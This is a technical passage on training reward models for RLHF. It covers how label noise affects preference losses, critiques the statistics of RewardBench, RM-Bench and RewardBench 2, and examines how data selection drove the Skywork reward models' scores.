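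The team then compared the validation labels with GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the highest average gaps, 54.4% among pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% among the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but it was not trained on these labels, so the strong correlation suggests that the ten models had found many label errors.

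The team sorted the training pairs by average gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and the rest were useful. When the team flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths, those pairs became useful training data as well.

How well the remedies worked depended on the pairs. On the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, the training loss fell quickly towards zero while the validation loss rose. Label smoothing helped on these pairs, while using the average gap as an adaptive margin helped only a little. On a group of pairs with small gaps, the margin helped slightly and label smoothing did almost nothing.

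The paper calls the improvement from adding this margin to all the data significant and recommends the margin for almost any preference data. But which methods did best depended on who had labelled the test data. On the original validation labels, the ordinary loss and the margin loss did best, peaking after about 4,500 steps, or nearly one pass through the training data. On GPT-4's labels, and on pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the annotators, the accuracy of the models trained with these two losses fluctuated. Models trained with flipped or smoothed labels were steadier and did better overall.

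The researchers conclude that the ordinary and margin models had overfitted to noise. Random label flips alone could not produce this pattern, because memorising random errors in the training data does not help a model predict different ones in the validation data. Some of the annotators' errors were probably systematic, although GPT-4 may also have systematic preferences.

The corrected labels also seemed to help in reinforcement learning. The team trained language models without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Drift increased steadily with the three reward models trained on corrected labels, but became sudden and erratic late in training with the ordinary and margin reward models.

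### Noise on close pairs and shared errors

Random flips are probably the mildest form of noise. Once the model has learned the general pattern, a flipped label on an easy pair stands out because it produces a large negative gap. On a close pair, a correct label might give a gap of 0.3 and a wrong one a gap of −0.3. Their logistic weights would be 0.43 and 0.57, and no function of the gap could separate them reliably.

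An average noise rate can hide this problem. Suppose two datasets each have 20% wrong labels. In the first, the errors are spread evenly across all pairs. In the second, half the pairs have no wrong labels and the other half have 40%. By the earlier formula, learning the noisy half would take nine times as many labels per pair as learning the first dataset.

Close preferences take a lot of evidence to identify, even when nobody makes a careless mistake. If 90% of people prefer A, a majority vote of three people is right more than 95% of the time. If 55% prefer A, it takes about 270 people to reach 95%. With only one label per pair, the model has to get the rest of the evidence from similar pairs.

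Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, created this kind of noise deliberately. They generated 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which stood in for the true preferences. The clean labels always favored the response with the higher score, while the noisy labels favored it with probability σ(d), where d is the gap between the two scores. The noise flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, mostly on close pairs. A perfect model tested on the noisy labels would therefore score only 66.4%.

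The team trained smaller reward models with the logistic loss on between 600 and 300,000 pairs, then recorded the highest true reward each could reach in best-of-N sampling. With clean labels, this peak grew in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, plus a constant. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. The general trend therefore held when a third of the labels were changed, though Aouad and colleagues suspect that it takes more data to show clearly when labels are noisy.

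The study used only the logistic loss, so it can't show whether another loss would have handled the noise better. But it does show why "noise" can be a misleading word for labels drawn with probability σ(d). The Bradley–Terry model assumes that labels are drawn this way, so a robust loss has no faulty assumption to correct here, even though a third of the labels name the worse response. Random flips do violate the assumption, because they limit how often people appear to prefer even a much better response.

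Errors that annotators share are worse than random ones. If most annotators choose a longer response even when a shorter one is better, more labels only make the model more confident in the wrong order. Any loss that trains the model to follow the majority's ranking will reproduce the mistake.

Testing a model on labels from the same annotators will not show whether it has learned a bias they share. Suppose two annotators share a bias that makes both wrong on 10% of pairs. On the other pairs they err independently, at a rate that brings their overall agreement to 73%. A perfect model would score 73% on labels from either annotator, while a model that had learned the bias but was otherwise perfect would score 83%.

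### How much noise training can tolerate

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse both random flips and noise on close pairs. Their theory covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, the counterparts of logistic, squared-error and hinge loss. It applies to a limited number of training steps, which is more realistic than assuming that training reaches a minimum.

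The set-up has two groups of prompts and two possible responses, each a single token. One response is better for the first group and the other for the second. The model represents each prompt as a vector, and the vectors in each group cluster around a typical direction. The result depends on how tight the clusters are, measured by γ, and how far apart they are.

If the clusters are far enough apart and there are N training examples, the error stays below a constant times

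exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

for noise rates up to one half minus a term that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N). In this formula only, d is the number of entries in each vector. With 512 entries and γ = 1, the exponential is practically zero. With γ = 1/8 it is 0.47, which guarantees almost nothing. For poorly separated data, the number of examples needed to tolerate a flip rate p grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2p)²), apart from logarithmic factors. This includes the same factor of 1/(1 − 2p)² as the simple calculation for one pair.

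The guarantee's limits on noise and error do not depend on the choice of loss. The loss affects only how many training steps the guarantee covers, because that number depends on how sharply the loss curves. This supports the idea that the data matter more than the loss, at least in this simplified problem.

Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama 3.1 8B to respond to statements about how an AI might behave. Accuracy stayed high at larger flip rates on the topic with well-separated vectors than on the topic with poorly separated ones, and the three losses followed similar trends. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups better and was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less well and was less robust. These tests are closer to sorting statements into two classes than to comparing two long answers, so real reward models may tolerate less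 noise.

### Losses built for noisy labels

Label smoothing is the best-known remedy, but it does not undo the effect of flips. For the logistic loss, φ(−d) = φ(d) + d, so the smoothed loss is

φ(d) + αd.

This is the average loss that would result from flipping the label with probability α. Smoothing therefore pulls predictions even further towards one half.

If developers know the flip rate p, they can remove its effect on the average loss by using

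φ(d) − (p / (1 − 2p)) · d.

The extra term has the opposite sign to the one in label smoothing. This corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the logistic loss on clean labels. But the loss on any single pair falls without limit as its gap grows, so memorising labels lowers the training loss even more. Another standard method, forward correction, accounts for the flips in the predicted probability and uses the loss −log((1 − 2p)σ(d) + p). With p = 0.1, this loss never exceeds about 2.3 on any pair.

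In the earlier example with 10% wrong labels, the mislabelled pairs carried 45% of the logistic weight. Either correction lowers that share to 31%. A fixed margin of 1, which is not a noise correction, lowers it to 28%. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 raises it to 82%, because it gives almost no weight to the pairs the model already ranks correctly. All of these methods treat every pair as equally likely to be mislabelled, so none addresses noise on close pairs in particular.

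#### Margins from optimal transport

*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calculates a new margin for every pair during training. Within each batch, it matches chosen responses to rejected ones using optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for a match is larger when the two responses have similar vectors and when the model does not yet score the chosen response much higher than the rejected one. The margin for a pair is the total penalty for matching its chosen response.

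As printed, the formula gives each of the B chosen responses in a batch a total weight of 1/B, so its margin cannot exceed 1/B. That is close to zero, so the code presumably rescales the margin.

To test robustness, the team took 20,000 pairs from the Skywork data and added 20% label noise at random. These are the accuracies on three other sets of preferences:

| Loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Average |
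|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 71.53 | 72.92 | 72.68 | 72.38 |
| Fixed margin | 70.43 | 77.60 | 73.85 | 73.96 |
| Label smoothing | 70.62 | 76.56 | 71.28 | 72.82 |
| PosReg | 71.08 | 79.17 | 75.11 | 75.12 |
| APLOT | 71.82 | 81.78 | 74.88 | 76.16 |

(The paper gives PosReg, another variant of the logistic loss, an average of 75.21, but its three scores average 75.12.)

APLOT's average accuracy is 3.8 points higher than that of the logistic loss. Most of that comes from HHH Alignment, where it gained 8.9 points. The scores suggest that this test has about 192 pairs, which would make the gain about 17 pairs. On Unified-Feedback, the gain was only 0.3 points, or about three pairs in a test of 1,000.

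The experiment doesn't include the same models trained without the added noise, so it can't show which loss the noise affected least. In a separate experiment without added noise, on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, APLOT's lead over the logistic loss was larger on all three tests, but the logistic scores came from an earlier paper. APLOT doesn't check for wrong labels. When the model orders a pair against its label, APLOT gives the pair a larger margin, whether the model or the label is wrong.

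APLOT did not clearly improve on the logistic loss with the Skywork data either. Trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it scored 92.1 on RewardBench, while Liu and colleagues' logistic model of the same size scored 92.5. On RM-Bench, APLOT scored 71.7 and the logistic model scored 70.1. Li and colleagues reached 94.4 on RewardBench by training Liu and colleagues' finished model further with APLOT, but they don't report results for the same extra training with the logistic loss.

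#### Leaving out suspicious labels

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal transport to exclude labels rather than to set margins. Its method, SelectiveRM, compares each response's label with the model's predictions for similar responses. It then matches only a chosen share of the labels to predictions and ignores the labels that fit worst.

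They first estimated the noise in public datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit responses) | People | 47.8% |

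The last two figures probably overstate the share of wrong labels. Pan and colleagues score responses one at a time, and they count 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, almost twice the number of comparisons. But a response in that dataset is "chosen" only relative to its partner, so the better of two poor answers can look mislabelled even if the comparison was right. The three datasets with low estimates avoid this problem because they all rate individual responses.

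For their main test, Pan and colleagues flipped labels in those three cleaner datasets and trained small networks on fixed vectors from an existing reward model. They measured R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that each model explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Forward correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
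| ILDE, the best earlier method | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Every method designed to handle label noise beat ordinary training. Most of SelectiveRM's improvement came from leaving out some labels, since a version that did only this scored 0.279, 0.450 and 0.751. SelectiveRM worked best when the share of labels it kept was about one minus the noise rate, which developers would have to estimate for real data.

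These gains may not carry over to pairwise accuracy. Suppose a model trained on clean labels gives a good response a probability of 0.9. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the best prediction falls to 0.74, and the squared error against a clean label of 1 rises from 0.01 to 0.07. R² would fall, but the responses could still be in the same order. In that case, a method that restored the original probabilities would give a much higher R² without improving pairwise accuracy.

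There is some evidence that SelectiveRM has a practical benefit. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.745 for safety on HarmBench after reinforcement learning against a SelectiveRM reward model, compared with 0.727 against an ordinarily trained one. For Llama 2 7B, the scores were 0.965 and 0.953.

### Raw labels and curated tests

Noise in the test labels is a good explanation for why accuracy levels off well below 100% on raw human comparisons. With 73% agreement, the highest achievable accuracy could easily be anywhere from 73% to 84%, which would leave little room for a better loss to raise measured accuracy.

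On RewardBench, by contrast, wrong test labels cannot be hiding large differences between losses if the label errors are unrelated to the model's own errors. In that case, a model's expected score cannot exceed the share of labels that are right. Liu and colleagues' logistic model scored 94.3 after they removed the overlapping prompts, so at most about 6% of the labels can be wrong. A true difference of 2 points between losses would then still be measured as nearly 1.8 points.

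If noise in the training labels had held all the models back, the more robust losses should have done better. The tempered log gives almost no weight to badly misordered pairs, yet it scored 0.9 points below the logistic loss. Label smoothing did not help in the NormBT experiments either. Random mistakes were probably rare in Liu and colleagues' data, since a reward model supplied most of the labels. If that reward model made consistent mistakes, no loss that relied on its labels could have corrected them.

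In experiments by Sun and colleagues, classifiers overtook Bradley–Terry models once more than about 10% of the labels were wrong. This is the best evidence that label noise can change which objective performs best. Developers with raw crowd labels may therefore gain more from changing the objective than Liu and colleagues did with their curated pairs, although cleaning the labels may help even more.

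## What pairwise accuracy can and cannot register

Wrong test labels cannot be hiding a large difference between losses on RewardBench, but the benchmark might hide differences in other ways. It may have too few prompts to show small gains, or accuracy may already be too close to 100% to rise much. It also checks only which of two responses the reward model scores higher, so a loss could make the model more useful without changing its accuracy.

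### How RewardBench adds up its scores

Before RewardBench, developers usually tested reward models on held-out pairs from earlier RLHF projects. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for such pairs at 60% to 70%, because the annotators disagreed so often. It keeps several of these older test sets as a separate category, where accuracy barely distinguished most of the top models. Eight of the paper's nine highest-ranked models scored between 71.4 and 75.3 in that category, although the same models' overall scores ranged from 76.9 to 89.0.

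For the four main categories, the team wanted pairs in which one response is better for a reason that people can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. The four category scores count equally, and within Reasoning, maths and coding count equally. This gives single pairs very unequal weights:

| Category | Pairs | Effect of one pair on the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 0.070 |
| Chat-Hard | 456 | 0.055 |
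| Safety | 740 | 0.034 |
| Reasoning, maths | 447 | 0.028 |
| Reasoning, coding | 984 | 0.013 |

One Chat pair counts as much as five or six coding pairs. The original paper's overall score also includes the older test sets at half weight, while Liu and colleagues leave them out, so ArmoRM, a leading reward model of 2024, scores 89.0 in the original paper and 90.8 in theirs.

### How small a difference the benchmark can show

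In the Gemma comparison, the logistic loss beat focal loss by 0.2 points on average. It owed this lead entirely to Chat, where it scored 95.8 and focal loss scored 94.3. That difference is five or six prompts. The ranking changes if we leave Chat out, or weight each category by its number of pairs:

| Loss | Four categories equally | Without Chat | Weighted by category size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 93.8 | 93.2 | 94.3 |
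| Logistic with temperature | 93.7 | 93.6 | 94.5 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 93.4 | 94.4 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Margin squared error | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6 | 91.9 | 90.9 |

Without Chat, the logistic loss comes fourth. The ranking depends on how much weight Chat gets, so it is not a sound basis for preferring one of the top five losses. It does not justify choosing the temperature loss either, because dropping a category after seeing the results is not a valid way to pick a winner.

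A standard error measures the uncertainty better. If a model gets a share p of n pairs right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the logistic model, this is 1.1 points on Chat and about 0.5 points on the overall average. If two models had been tested on different sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be about 0.7 points.

However, the models were scored on the same prompts, and many of the same ones were probably difficult for both. A pair that both models get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference in their accuracy. The right test is therefore McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs on which exactly one model is correct and checks whether one model is correct on more of them than chance would explain.

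Suppose the logistic model got five more Chat pairs right than the focal model. If they disagreed on only five pairs and the logistic model was right on all of them, a fair coin would produce a result this lopsided about 6% of the time. If they disagreed on 25 pairs and the logistic model was right on 15, the figure would be 42%. The published table gives only category scores, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, but neither is convincing evidence that the logistic model is more accurate.

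If two models disagree on 3% of the pairs in every category, the standard error of the difference between their overall averages would be 0.37 points, and a gap would need to be about 0.7 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The overall averages for the top five losses are within 0.5 points of each other. With the same rate of disagreement, a test would need nearly 60,000 pairs, compared with RewardBench's 2,985, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points.

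The gaps for the bottom three losses are harder to attribute to chance. Compared with the logistic model, the tempered log model got about 18 more Chat-Hard pairs wrong, the squared-error model about 20 more Chat pairs, and the pointwise model about 75 more Chat pairs. Even if the tempered log and logistic models disagreed on 50 Chat-Hard pairs, a 34-to-16 split in the logistic model's favor would be unlikely to result from the choice of prompts alone.

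These errors account only for the choice of test prompts. Retraining the same model with another random seed would add more variation. NormBT trained each of its models with five seeds, and the error on the difference between the two methods was still about 0.6 points.

So RewardBench is too coarse to rank the best losses. Under the 3% assumption, though, it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain and would almost certainly have detected a two-point gain. Its coarseness can hide small improvements, but it doesn't explain why none of the seven replacements produced a large one.

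### Near the top of the scale

Gains also look smaller as scores approach 100%. Suppose a new loss corrects one in ten of a model's mistakes. A model that scores 60% would rise by 4 points, but one that scores 93.8% would rise by only 0.6. The standard error shrinks too, but only by about half, so the same proportional reduction in mistakes becomes harder to detect.

Parts of RewardBench were near this limit from the start. In the original paper, 12 of the 20 best open models scored above 95 on Chat. One of them made just two mistakes on the 358 pairs but scored only 83.6 overall, so a high Chat score was weak evidence of a model's other abilities. Chat-Hard left much more room for improvement, since the best of the 20 scored 76.8. By October 2024, Liu and colleagues' logistic model had reached 91.4.

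Liu and colleagues later filtered their data further, added back 20,000 pairs they had discarded, and reached 96.8 with a 27-billion-parameter model. This removed nearly half of the errors that remained at 93.8. An equal gain from a change of loss would have been easy to see on the same benchmark. However, the team did not release that model and wrote that it was unclear whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

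### Overlapping prompts

High scores can also come from contamination, where test material gets into the training data. The team removed about 5,000 pairs after a check found runs of seven to 13 words shared by the training prompts and RewardBench. The maintainers suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which had generated these prompts, had seen the benchmark's prompts during its own training. The same check found 15,349 suspicious prompts in Preference 700K, a collection that many other developers had used.

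Removing contaminated data normally lowers a score, but here the scores rose:

| Model | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with overlap | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, overlap removed | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, with overlap | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B, overlap removed | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

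Liu and colleagues write that every category except Chat improved, but this is true only of the smaller model. For the larger one, the category that fell was Chat-Hard. They suggest that scores rose because many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench. Scores may also have risen because they used a small validation set to decide when to stop the new runs. The increases are also small enough to be partly luck.

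Seeing a test prompt in training may not help a reward model much, because the model learns which of two responses is better, and the training data may contain different responses from the test. After the cleaning, 460 RewardBench prompts still matched something in the training data. When the team removed those matches as well, the scores hardly changed.

All eight losses in the Gemma comparison used the data with the overlap. If contamination had raised them all to the same high score, removing the overlap should have lowered the logistic model's score, so contamination is a poor explanation for the similar results.

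Developers can also fit a benchmark without copying its prompts, by repeatedly choosing the data and settings that raise its score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models the team trained itself, which may be a sign of such fitting.

### Harder tests

If saturation hides differences between losses, those differences should reappear on a harder test. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides one by changing only small details of a response. In one example, a correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong answer 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

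The benchmark has 1,327 prompts. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, and each one comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every style of the correct response with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "easy" when the correct response has the more elaborate style, "hard" when the wrong response does, and "normal" when the styles match.

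In October 2024, the best of nearly 40 models on this benchmark was Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which averaged 70.1, compared with 92.5 on RewardBench. On this benchmark's hard comparisons it scored 46.6, which is worse than guessing, with 28.4 in maths and 30.7 in coding. These scores left plenty of room for a better loss to produce a measurable improvement.

Hard accuracy can be misleading on its own, though. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4 on hard comparisons and only 57.5 on easy ones, so it presumably gives plain responses higher scores whether or not they are correct. A change in training that raises hard accuracy and lowers easy accuracy may mainly change which style the model scores higher. BT-BSR had this pattern, and its strongest penalty raised the average of the hard and easy scores by only 0.7 points.

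RewardBench 2 makes the task harder in another way. In most of the test, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, and covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The highest average in their 2025 table was 84.1, from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

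A harder test is not always better at telling models apart. The instruction-following category has only 160 prompts but counts for a sixth of the average score. For a model like the original 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which scored 75.8, the standard error of the average is about 1.1 points, twice as large as on RewardBench. Requiring a model to beat three wrong responses magnifies differences between models. If its chances of beating each one were independent, raising them from 90% to 92% would raise its chance of beating all three from 73% to 78%. But the larger error roughly cancels this advantage, so the test can tell models apart better only if its questions are better.

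That Skywork model's score on RewardBench rose by 0.5 points after the team removed the overlapping prompts. On RewardBench 2, the cleaned version scored 75.3, 0.5 points below the original. Neither benchmark gives much reason to think that one version is better.

For larger differences, the new questions can help a lot. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, on the same preference data and with the logistic loss. One run used a low learning rate for one epoch, and the other used a much higher rate for three:

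| Measure | Low rate, one epoch | High rate, three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78.8 | 77.0 |
| RM-Bench | 66.9 | 66.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 60.0 | 49.8 |
| Best-of-N results | 53.6 | 48.0 |

The last row gives the average score on other tasks when each reward model chose the best of 16 responses. The second model scored clearly lower, and only RewardBench 2 showed much sign of the gap. Saturation can't explain why the original benchmark showed so little of it, since both models scored far below 100% there. Some differences between losses could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

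There is still little evidence on how different losses compare on these tests. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, all with the logistic loss. The RM-Bench results for BT-BSR and APLOT don't suggest that modified losses gain a large advantage on harder tests, but neither result comes from comparing several losses with equal tuning.

Liu, Yao and colleagues made a related comparison that did produce larger differences. They took reward models with a scoring head and DPO models trained on the same preference data, and used DPO's log-probability ratio as a score:

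| Training data | Scoring head | DPO | DPO without the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

DPO did better on all four datasets, by 2 to 5.3 points. Its loss is the same logistic function of a gap, so the improvement comes from how the model calculates a score, not from the loss formula. DPO lost this advantage without the reference model. The result also shows that RM-Bench can detect differences between models trained on the same pairs.

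### What the order of two scores leaves out

Even a very large test with perfect labels would not measure most of what the scores contain. Multiplying every score by ten keeps each pair in the same order, so pairwise accuracy doesn't change. But for two responses whose scores originally differ by 0.8, it raises the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one from 69% to 99.97%. If people really choose that response 69% of the time, the original model is well calibrated and the rescaled one is very overconfident.

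The Ties category in RewardBench 2 partly addresses this. One of its prompts asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. Suppose one reward model scores "red" at 5, "green" at 4.8 and a wrong answer at 1, while a second gives them 9, 3 and 2.5. Both models rank the correct answers above the wrong one. But reinforcement learning against the second would favour "red" over "green" much more strongly than "green" over the wrong answer. The Ties score therefore also depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

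The spread of a reward model's scores also affects how quickly a language model learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning depends on both its accuracy and the variance of the scores it gives to the language model's own responses.

The reason is easiest to see for a simplified language model that can adjust the probability of each response separately. Let π(y) be the current probability of response y, r(y) its score, and V the average score of the responses that the model currently writes. With one prompt and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, π(y) changes at the rate

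π(y)² · (r(y) − V) − π(y) · Σ π(y′)² · (r(y′) − V),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′. Scores enter only through their distance from the average. If the responses that the language model actually writes all have nearly the same score, it learns slowly, even when the scores are in perfect order.

Suppose a language model writes a good response half the time and a mediocre one half the time, and almost never writes a terrible one. Two reward models score the three responses like this:

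| | Good | Mediocre | Terrible | Pairwise accuracy | Initial rate for the good response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1.1 | 1.0 | −10 | 100% | 0.0125 |
| Second reward model | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 0.25 |

The second reward model makes a bad mistake by scoring the terrible response above the mediocre one. Yet the language model initially learns to write the good response 20 times as fast with it, because it gives clearly different scores to the two responses the language model usually writes. Most of the first reward model's score range goes to setting apart a response that the language model hardly ever writes.

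The first reward model would still eventually lead the language model to the good response, and unlike the second, it has no misordered pair that could do harm later. Developers could also multiply the first model's scores by 20, although the right factor would probably differ between prompts. Algorithms that rescale scores within each prompt would remove part of the problem.

Reward models trained with different losses can rank every pair the same way and still spread their scores differently, as the ideal gaps for the 70% pair showed.

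### Accuracy and results after reinforcement learning

Accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness better for some uses than for others. It predicts well for best-of-N sampling, which needs only the order of the scores. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt, on tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions. The models' RewardBench 2 averages had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tasks.

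They also used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by reinforcement learning with PPO. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. These are some of the results:

| Reward model started from | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, high learning rate | 49.8 | 60.2 |
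| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 21.9 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 |

A very inaccurate reward model badly hurt the language model trained against it, but above a modest level, more accuracy made no visible difference. Nine reward models came from the same family as the language model and had seen similar prompts in training. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the language models trained against them all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between the reward models' scores and the language models' final scores was about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

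The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the language model. It started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base with Tulu but had different later training. Malik and colleagues think this mismatch is the main cause, and advise developers to copy a successful reward model's recipe instead of using the finished model. Their finding fits the analysis by Razin and colleagues, in which a reward model's usefulness for training depends on the responses that the particular language model writes. But Malik and colleagues did not test whether low variance explained the small improvement.

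They also tried several settings and reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run. This makes the comparison fairer, but it could hide that policies learned more slowly from one reward model than from another, or that a reward model became misleading later in training. The similar results therefore don't show that the nine reward models were equally good in every respect.

Other studies have also found weak links. Liu, Yao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results after PPO, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They call the first correlation strong in their abstract, but its p-value is 0.07. The comparison used only four reward models, each tested on maths, coding and safety. The team used hard accuracy for two of these areas and normal accuracy for the third. This is too little data to establish that one benchmark predicts better than the other.

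*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with results after RLHF. A selection effect may explain part of this. When all the models score high, the remaining differences may reflect chance or how closely developers tuned their models to the benchmark, more than the quality of the reward.

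Given these results, a new loss that raises accuracy by a point or two may make no difference after PPO, and one that leaves accuracy unchanged may still help, as allowing ties did for the video generator in *SoliReward*.

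## How much the data and the base model matter

The losses in the Gemma comparison all learned from the same 80,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, in which they kept the logistic loss and changed the training data. These are the RewardBench scores for their two base models:

| Training data | Gemma 2 27B, average | Gemma, Chat-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama, Chat-Hard |
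|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 88.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 67.3 |
| Own collection, 378K | 92.6 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 84.5 |
| Selected 80K | 93.8 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 87.3 |
| Refined 66K | 96.3 | – | 94.9 | – |

Replacing 700,000 pairs with the selected 80,000 raised Gemma's average by 5.7 points. Gains on Chat-Hard account for 4.9 of those points. The Chat score fell from 97.5 to 95.8.

The largest gain in the table, 4.5 points, came from changing the data rather than filtering it. Preference 700K combines HH-RLHF, Reddit comparisons, UltraFeedback and five other sources, while the 378K collection that replaced it uses mostly newer datasets. One of these, OffsetBias, pairs good responses with rejected ones that read well but contain specific errors, which is close to what Chat-Hard tests. Selecting 80,000 of the 378,000 pairs added another 1.2 points.

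The amount of training also changed. The paper says two passes through the 378,000 pairs matched the number of updates in the other runs. That could be true of the run with one pass through 700,000 pairs, but two passes through 80,000 pairs take less than a quarter as many updates at the same batch size. The smaller dataset therefore did better with much less training, though the longer run may have started to overfit.

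### How the team chose the pairs

About 93% of the 378,000 pairs came from Magpie, a family of four synthetic datasets in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the responses. ArmoRM had scored the responses, and the team scored each pair by averaging the scores of its chosen and rejected responses. Because ArmoRM often rated the smallest model's responses above those of the larger ones, the team subtracted 0.1 from pairs written by Llama 3 8B and 0.05 from pairs written by Llama 3 70B. It then kept the top 30% of the maths pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. This left 59,539 pairs, half of them about maths.

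Averaging the scores favours pairs in which both responses are good, whether or not one is clearly better. A pair with scores of 0.20 and 0.18 would rank above a pair with 0.20 and 0.05, although the second has a clearer winner. Liu and colleagues say the rule worked in practice but do not claim it is the best one.

For safety, they used WildGuardMix, which contains refusals and compliant answers to both harmful and harmless prompts. In each pair, they labeled the refusal as better if the prompt was harmful and the compliant answer as better if it was harmless. An early version of their reward model already ordered most of the ordinary pairs correctly, so they dropped the ordinary pairs and kept the adversarial ones, whose prompts try to trick the model. Training on all the adversarial pairs hurt general ability more than it helped safety. They then kept only the adversarial pairs that the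 earlier model had ordered correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss elsewhere.

This last filter does the opposite of focal loss, which concentrates on the pairs a model gets wrong. It is closer to the tempered log, which gives badly misordered pairs almost no weight, but the filter uses an earlier model to choose which pairs to ignore, and that choice is fixed for the whole run.

The team added 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias and 7,221 from HelpSteer2, keeping only the HelpSteer2 pairs in which annotators rated the chosen response more helpful. Most of the pairs removed during selection came from Magpie, so OffsetBias's share of the data rose from about 2% to 10%. The 1.2-point gain from selection may therefore be due as much to this new balance as to the quality of the remaining Magpie pairs.

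After releasing the models, the team inspected the data by hand and filtered it with several language models. This left 66,000 pairs and raised Gemma's score by another 2.5 points. The paper does not describe the filtering criteria, and its authors' doubt about overfitting to RewardBench also applies to this score.

### Whether the gains appear on other benchmarks

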